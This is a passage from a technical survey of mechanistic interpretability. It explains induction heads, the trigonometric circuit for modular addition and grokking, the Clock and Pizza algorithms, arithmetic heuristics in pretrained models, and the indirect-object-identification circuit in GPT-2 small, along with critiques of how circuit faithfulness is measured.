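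Induction can also work through the query instead of the keys. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this second method in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and brings its position forward. The induction head then uses that position, shifted by one, in its query. In the example, the first head would find "owl" at position 1 and the second would attend to position 2. GPT-2 small also uses induction heads in its circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence.

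### Reading the circuit from the weights

To find which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of each pair and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the matrices. One first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token, stood out because several second-layer heads read its output through their keys. The researchers later found a bug in this calculation. The link to the previous-token head remained after the correction, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Those two can probably match on more than one token, which would help when A has had several different successors.

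The researchers then ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words follow which are useless on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places.

The researchers also checked the eigenvalues of the matrices. If a matrix that turns tokens into scores has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises its own scores. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In every induction head, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive both for the matching product above and for the matrix that copies. This result was not built into the choice of heads, because the researchers picked them for their strong composition, which does not make eigenvalues positive. The test is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual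 tokens.

The attention pattern alone would have been misleading. It shows that the last "owl" attends to "fig", but not that it does so because of the "owl" before "fig". Gradient-based methods can also miss this. At an attention share of 0.974, a small change in the key changes the share only about a tenth as much as it would at 0.5, so the earlier "owl" appears to matter little even though it determines where the head attends.

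### A sudden change during training

Olsson and colleagues asked how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change in the weights. The term often refers to learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, but they used a broader measure, the drop in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They defined induction heads by behaviour so that they could look for them in models whose weights they couldn't fully read. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

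"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers at different points in training. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly. Before the change, the loss fell by less than 0.15 from an early position in the text to a later one, and afterwards it fell by about 0.4. A drop of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. In the small models, the change came after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a bump. One-layer models showed no induction heads, no bump and hardly any improvement.

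Predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* changed as one would expect from induction. After the transition, models were better at completing "Dursleys", a name the paragraph repeats. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things can appear together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

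kⱼ ← a·kⱼ + (1 − a)·kⱼ₋₁

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns separately for each head. One-layer models with these "smeared" keys went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than the shared timing, because the researchers had removed the very obstacle that stops a one-layer model from matching on the previous token. It leaves open whether the smeared keys also made other useful mechanisms possible.

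### What happens when the heads are removed

Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time. By their measure, induction heads were responsible for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models, and still were at the end of training. Removing these heads also clearly reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers. Their share is harder to estimate there because MLP neurons may combine a head's output with other information, in which case the effect of removing the head includes the loss of everything that depended on the combination.

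A few heads did not fit this pattern. Late in training, one six-layer attention-only model developed a head that was not an induction head, yet removing it had an effect similar to undoing the transition. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changed in-context learning in the opposite direction from removing the others.

Removing one head at a time can also make the heads look less important than they are. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews a training study in which many induction heads arose in parallel and their effects added up. When the researchers in that study removed the strongest head, weaker ones took its place with almost no loss of accuracy.

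### How the circuit forms

The same study explains part of the suddenness. The researchers held chosen activations fixed during training, a method they call clamping, to separate three components of the circuit. One copies the previous token forward, one matches the query to the key, and one copies the answer to the output. Each improved gradually, but a correct answer needs all three, which is enough to make the result look abrupt. If each component worked independently 30% of the time, the circuit would succeed on fewer than 3% of attempts. At 90% each, it would succeed on 73%.

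The matching step took longer to learn when there were more classes of input to recognise, and the copying step took longer when there were more possible output labels. The timing of the transition therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed the process mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a minimal task and a modified transformer. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension for each parameter. They proved that in their setting the path stays within a 19-dimensional subspace, and found in experiments that only three of these dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. Within those three, the time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make the head take about four times as long to appear.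 The proof covers only this simplified setting, so it does not by itself predict when the transition will occur in a model trained on ordinary text.

### From small models to large ones

The models that Olsson and colleagues studied ranged up to 13 billion parameters, but they had no full set of ablations for the largest series. For those models they relied mainly on the shared timing, which was also less precise, with about 15 snapshots per model compared with 200 for each small one. They rated their own evidence as follows:

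| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The case for large models also rests on heads that do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model repeats random sequences but also helps to translate. While the model writes a sentence in German, the head attends to the word that should come next in the English or French version. Another head handles lines such as "June grape: 1", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On similar problems, it directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. Such heads could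 follow a looser version of the rule, in which A and B need only resemble what came before. These few examples make this plausible, but they can't establish what share of in-context learning works this way.

Olsson and colleagues raise a serious alternative for larger models, which have more heads and so more room for other kinds of composition. If these other kinds form at the same time as induction heads, induction heads could account for less than half of the improvement and the timing would look the same.

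Their measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, also misses most of the advantage of larger models. After the transition, that drop was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so an explanation of the later drop would not account for it.

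*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supplies some of the missing ablations, though only on a narrow task. Models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to learn the patterns in synthetic token sequences from the sequences themselves. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero at once reduced the two smaller models to chance, while the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the damage was not simply due to the number of heads removed. The largest model's remaining accuracy suggests that it had some other way to use the context, even on a task that suits induction. Ordinary text suits induction less well, because a word like "the" is followed by many different words within a single document.

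Barez and colleagues conclude that larger models use the same basic principle, passing context forward and retrieving tokens by matching, but that the mechanism is more complicated. SAEs trained on attention head activity learn families of features for recurring patterns, only some of which correspond to what researchers had attributed to induction heads. In these models, the two-head circuit may be one part of a computation spread over many features and layers.

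## Adding modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer

Unlike an induction head, which copies an answer that is already in the text, a model doing modular addition has to compute the answer. The sum of a and b modulo P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P. Days of the week work this way with P = 7. If we number the days from 0 to 6, five days after day 4 is day 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

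In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo P = 113 and recovered its algorithm as a formula. The model has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 227,000 parameters. It receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and predicts the answer at the last one. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set) with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

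The model soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the test pairs, which it had not seen. Its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on similar tasks.

### Addition as rotation

The numbers from 0 to P − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle. Adding a and b then means turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b. A full turn leads back to the start, which has the same effect as taking the remainder after dividing by P. Each step from one number to the next can also cover k places on the circle. The angle for a is then w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/P, and k is called the frequency. For P = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, since k and P − k give mirror images.

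At each frequency it uses, the model's embedding supplies the sine and cosine of two angles, x = w_k a and y = w_k b. The attention and MLP layers combine them according to two trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The output matrices then give each candidate answer c the score cos(w_k(a+b−c)). If z is the angle for c, this score is

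cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This last step is linear because cos z and sin z are fixed numbers for each c, which the matrices can store. When P is prime, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is the correct answer. The logit of c is a weighted sum of its scores at the frequencies.

With P = 7, a = 4, b = 5 and k = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.90 and −0.43 for a, and −0.22 and −0.97 for b. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97 for the sum, which are the cosine and sine of the angle for 2. The score is therefore 1 for c = 2, and 0.62 for the neighbouring candidates 1 and 3.

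| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each frequency gives some wrong answers scores almost as high as the correct answer's, but the other frequencies give those same answers low scores. The correct answer leads the closest wrong answer by 0.38 with one frequency and by 3.5 with all three.

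With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, one place short of a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The model that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6. A single frequency with five times the weight would put the correct answer only 0.008 ahead of the closest wrong one.

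McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every rival by more than δm if the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For P = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. Squaring the modulus raises that number only to eight. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

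### Where the multiplication happens

The identities require the model to multiply a function of a by a function of b, which no linear map can do. According to Nanda and colleagues, attention does part of this work. At "=", a head divides its attention between the two numbers, and its share on a is approximately

A = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))

plus a similar term in sines. If the head copies the cosine from each position, its output is

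A cos(wa) + (1 − A) cos(wb) = ½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

Expanding the square produces the term −2α cos(wa) cos(wb), which provides the product in the first identity. Two of the four heads work this way, each at a single frequency. The other two have attention patterns that almost exactly complement each other, so together they only make the embedded sines and cosines larger.

### What removing the frequencies does

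The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies. Subtracting them leaves less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. The predicted functions of a + b explain 93% to 98% of the variance in MLP activity along these ten directions. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance of the logits.

Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the logits. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much worse, while deleting any other frequency did not increase it. When they kept only the five, the test loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions from the MLP activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

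The weak components of this model's logits are therefore noise, and a researcher can leave them out without losing anything. But size is an imperfect guide to causal effect even in this model. The embedding contains a sixth frequency of noticeable size that has almost no causal effect, because later parts of the model hardly use it.

Four more models, trained from different random starts, each used three or four frequencies, but the frequencies differed between models. Every model that the researchers trained with weight decay and that generalised used some version of the algorithm. The formula fit less well in a model trained on 80% of the pairs, where they found only two key frequencies and the formula explained 64% of the variance of the logits. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input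 one step at a time. The paper's interventions show that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies.

### The circuit grows before accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final five frequencies, they looked for them earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the circuit starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the model comes to depend on the circuit for answers it had previously memorised.

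| Epochs | Training and test loss | What the measures show |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls too, so the model is memorising without the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, so the circuit is forming |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | The weights shrink sharply as the memorised answers disappear |

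The circuit grew for 8,000 epochs while accuracy on the test pairs barely reflected this growth. The memorised answers were still adding noise to the logits. Restricting the model to the five frequencies during this period improved its accuracy, so the model could have generalised earlier without that noise.

Weight decay seems to drive the change. Storing more pairs takes larger weights, while the rotation algorithm needs weights of about the same size however many pairs there are. Models without weight decay or another form of regularisation never grokked. With P = 53, where there are fewer pairs to memorise, the model generalised only after the researchers made weight decay five times as strong. With P = 401, or with at least 60% of the pairs for P = 113, models generalised straight away.

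Limited data had the same effect on induction. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model to predict repeated subsequences. The model improved abruptly on training and test data together when it saw new sequences at every step, but when it saw only 512 examples, it memorised them first and generalised later. Sudden improvement can therefore occur without a gap between training and test performance, whereas grokking requires both. The researchers could not predict from their measures when the sudden improvement would occur.

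*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why a model ends up with these five frequencies and not others. In the two-layer networks it describes, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on how large each one is at the start and how far its phases are out of alignment. That would explain why the frequencies differ between random starts.

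### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can also add on a circle without adding the angles directly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks with P = 59. They called the algorithm above the Clock and described another, the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the positions of a and b on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

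All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc like slices of a pizza. The midpoint gives half the required angle, so the network must double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for an MLP layer, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score of c becomes

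|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor makes the Pizza less reliable when a and b are far apart on the circle. With P = 7 and k = 1, the pairs 4 + 5, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all have the answer 2. In the Clock, the correct answer scores 1 for all three pairs. In the Pizza, it scores 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. The score for 3 + 6 is lowest because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre. At k = 2 they are close together, and the score is 0.90.

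Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed to be uniform. In the second network, the logit of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b. They reduced its embedding to a single circle and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. With three circles, the network got 91.4% of the answers right, while the standard transformer got all of them. The network got the remaining answers right by using three more circles. Numbers that are opposite each other on the main circles lie close together on these extra ones. The extra circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy, and an analysis that kept only the strongest circles would have missed their contribution.

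The researchers then varied how far attention could depart from uniform. As this freedom increased, networks tended to shift from the Pizza to the Clock, though wider networks needed more freedom before they shifted. These results cover only networks whose embeddings formed almost perfect circles. Among networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and at most 12% of the deeper ones met this criterion. Some of the remaining networks had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain their algorithms.

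### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one more general algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller moduli, but a frequency can do something similar. At k = 14, answers 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron with that frequency responds to the correct answer and to those 8 or 16 away from it. Other frequencies pick out other sets, and only the correct answer is in all of them. This description fits every type of network the researchers tested, but it doesn't specify how a particular network calculates the sets.

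Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks do not use the Clock at all. They start from the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are fixed phases. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, all the neurons with one frequency depend on just two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, multiplied by two. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers, which trace out a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the Clock's circle.

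They tested this on two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs at one frequency, and the points formed the Pizza's disc. The torus appeared only in an MLP that received the embeddings of a and b side by side. The neurons in the supposed Clock network were also most active when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of the Pizza.

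This is strong evidence against the claim that attention has already added the angles before the MLP layer. The networks still differ, since Zhong and colleagues also measured differences in the logits and gradients, later in the computation. For the model with P = 113, the evidence casts doubt on how much of the multiplication attention does. If the neurons' inputs contain mainly separate waves in a and b, the ReLU must produce most of the products. The frequencies, the formula for the logits and the ablations don't depend on where the multiplication happens.

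### Arithmetic in larger pretrained models

A model trained on ordinary text has no single task that would reward such a compact solution. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four pretrained models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". All are much larger than the small models in the classic cases, ranging from GPT-J, with about six billion parameters, to Llama 3 70B. Most of the reported results are for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, in which numbers up to 1,000 are single tokens.

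Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model write the answer. When everything outside this circuit was replaced by its average, faithfulness was 0.96. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

Many of these neurons follow narrow rules. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when an operand lies in a certain range. No single rule determines the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 satisfies more of the applicable rules than other numbers do, and the small increases in its logit add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They assigned 91% of the important neurons to types of rule that they had defined by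 looking at activation patterns. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped by at least 60% with those that fitted the rule.

Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit that type's rule by 29 points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The drop was limited partly because other rules still favoured the correct answer. On prompts the model got wrong, the neurons' combined contribution to the correct logit was a little smaller than on those it got right. A shortage of rules did not cause these mistakes, since the prompts it got wrong matched slightly more of the neurons.

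These rules also developed differently from the circuit for modular addition. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rules accumulated gradually from the earliest snapshot that did arithmetic well, and the researchers found no earlier mechanism that the rules replaced. Removing the 25 most relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about three mid-sized pretrained models. It reports that they represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and add them with the Clock algorithm. The two accounts overlap because a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to a final digit follows a wave with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that pretrained models use such periodic features but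 consider them only part of the mechanism, because rules about ranges are not periodic.

The mechanism may also vary with the form of the question. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared circuits for different versions of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. In three of five pairs of versions, each circuit also worked on the other version's prompts. In the other two pairs, only one circuit did.

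## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

Researchers trained the small models behind the induction and modular addition results largely to study them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on ordinary web text, so any circuit in it shares the model's 144 attention heads with everything else the model does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced one such circuit from input to output.

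The task is called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A simple way to find the answer is to list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. These figures compare only the two names, and another word can still have a higher logit than both. This may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on similar prompts. The circuit explains how the model chooses between "Mary" and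 "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Each head has a two-number label that gives its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
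| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | "to" | varies |

Two kinds of attention heads detect the repetition at the second "John". The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", using the information about the preceding word that the previous-token heads stored there. In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a signal that the name has occurred before, rather than to predict "went".

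The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information from the second "John" to the final word, "to". Their output enters the name movers' queries and lowers those heads' attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary", with an average share of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed other names through the heads' output-value matrices. The name they had passed in was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

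The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where it first occurred. The researchers separated these signals by activation patching. If they take the heads' output from a sentence that begins "When John and Mary", the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is now where "Mary" stands in the original sentence. With this output patched in, the model preferred "John", and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. Across six such combinations, the difference was close to

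2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. The position appears to be relative, since adding words to the start of the sentence that supplied the patch made no difference.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backward from the logits. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they replaced its output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and held all the other heads at their original values so that the change couldn't affect later heads.

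### Heads that lower the right answer and heads in reserve

The two negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the score of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that this protects the model from overconfidence. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.99 and the other name is correct, its loss is 4.6. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that later work identified head 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a token that other heads are already copying from the text.

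The researchers discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the researchers chose the eight with the largest direct effects as the backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had resembled weaker name movers, two had copied both names about equally, and two had mainly followed "John". The ablation also made the effect of the negative heads less negative overall, and head 10.7 even began to favour the correct name. One might expect this of a head that suppresses copying, since the ablation left it less copying to suppress.

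Wang and colleagues guess that the backup heads come from dropout during training, which discourages a model from depending on any single part. They did not test this.

### Why a strong head can look weak

Because of this compensation, a head's direct effect can differ from its effect under ablation. The direct effect is what the head contributes to the output while the other heads stay fixed, but the ablation effect also includes how later heads respond. Suppose the name movers contribute 3 to the logit difference in the intact model, and removing them causes other heads to contribute 2.8 more than before. Ablation then shows an effect of 0.2, so a researcher who kept only parts with an ablation effect above 0.5 would leave the name movers out of the circuit.

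The same pattern appears when whole classes are removed from the isolated circuit. In these runs, the circuit began with a logit difference of 2.62.

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference left |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 3 name movers | 2.11 |
| 2 previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| 4 induction heads | 0.97 |
| 3 duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| 2 negative name movers | 4.07 |

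The name movers seem to matter least of all the classes of heads that help the model choose the correct name, although they write the answer. The S-inhibition heads matter most because the circuit has no good substitute for them. The backup heads don't make up for their loss, since they too depend largely on the inhibition signal to favor "Mary".

The order of removal also matters. Removing head 9.9 lowers the difference from 2.62 to 2.26, and removing 10.0 as well lowers it to 1.91. Head 9.6 is also one of the three heads with the largest direct effect in favour of the correct answer, but removing it after the other two raises the difference to 2.11, which on its own would suggest that 9.6 works against that answer.

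Ablating a head together with its likely substitutes helps, but requires knowing which heads those are. Measuring direct effects avoids the problem of substitution for heads that write to the output, but it can't replace ablation for the duplicate-token or S-inhibition heads, which act almost entirely through other heads.

### The circuit's scores on its own tests

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them. The averages came from sentences with the same template but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Using these averages preserves the grammar and the information that a name should come next, but removes which names occurred and whether one was repeated. The circuit alone had a logit difference of 3.10, or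 87% of the whole model's 3.56.

That figure, however, was measured with the MLP layers intact. When the researchers ablated every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The 26 heads move most of the information the task needs between words, but they do not perform the task without the MLP layers.

A high score for the circuit alone can also conceal missing parts, such as a second mechanism that does the same job. The researchers therefore removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the model M and compared the results:

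incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this number should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets with a score of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire lead for the correct name. These sets mixed heads from different classes, and the researchers could not explain them. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

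To find unnecessary parts, they tested whether each head made a difference once some other set of heads was gone. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Two backup heads barely passed, each changing the difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name movers and negative heads had been removed.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. But the simpler circuit did worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. The number of heads needed depends on the test. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), three heads in GPT-2 small were enough to pass a sufficiency threshold of 0.9, while no pair scored above 0.466. Two heads were enough in each of five retrained models.

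### How much the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the main test with different but reasonable choices.

| Change in the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
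| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

The score also depended on the order of the names. It was higher for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than for those that begin "When Mary and John", although the answer is "Mary" in both.

The first change in the table is the most serious for the original claim, because Wang and colleagues described a circuit of specific connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Such a score is no better than 100%, because it means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. The test has therefore removed something that normally weakens that preference.

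The order of averaging matters because the model's logit difference is close to zero on some sentences. Suppose it is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 3.5/4.1, or 85%, but the separate percentages are 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. These extreme cases are weak evidence about the circuit, but even the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit's score on individual sentences is often far from the 87% average.

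Some of this variation would remain even with better measurement, because the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing the other heads with averages from sentences about three people leaves intact whatever makes the model output a name. Zero ablation deletes that too, so a circuit must include it to pass. Miller and colleagues showed this effect of ablation choice in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only information about position. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out if the ablation swaps in values from another input of the same length, since that changes nothing. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference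 circuit and the method used the same kind of ablation.

### Sentences that repeat both names

The procedure of crossing out repeated names should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives her something. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these texts, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors. The circuit therefore correctly predicts a weakness in the model, but the procedure doesn't explain why the model still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time when both names were repeated.

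Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model becomes less certain as "Mary" is repeated, while the isolated circuit hardly changes. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the ablation. The circuit includes the routes that detect repetition at the second "John", but not the equivalent routes at the second "Mary", which the original sentences never needed. Mean ablation removes the "Mary" routes, so only the repetition of "John" can reach the S-inhibition heads, and this in effect helps the circuit choose the right name. Head 8.6 divides its attention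 between the later "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

The researchers then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The new circuits contained all the heads of the original and added only connections from additional words. The overlap in connections was 92% with two mentions of "Mary" and 85% with three. This is the best evidence for the view that Wang and colleagues found the right heads, even if they described the algorithm too narrowly. Several other findings, including the copying by the name movers and the separate signals for position and name, do not depend on the 87% figure either.

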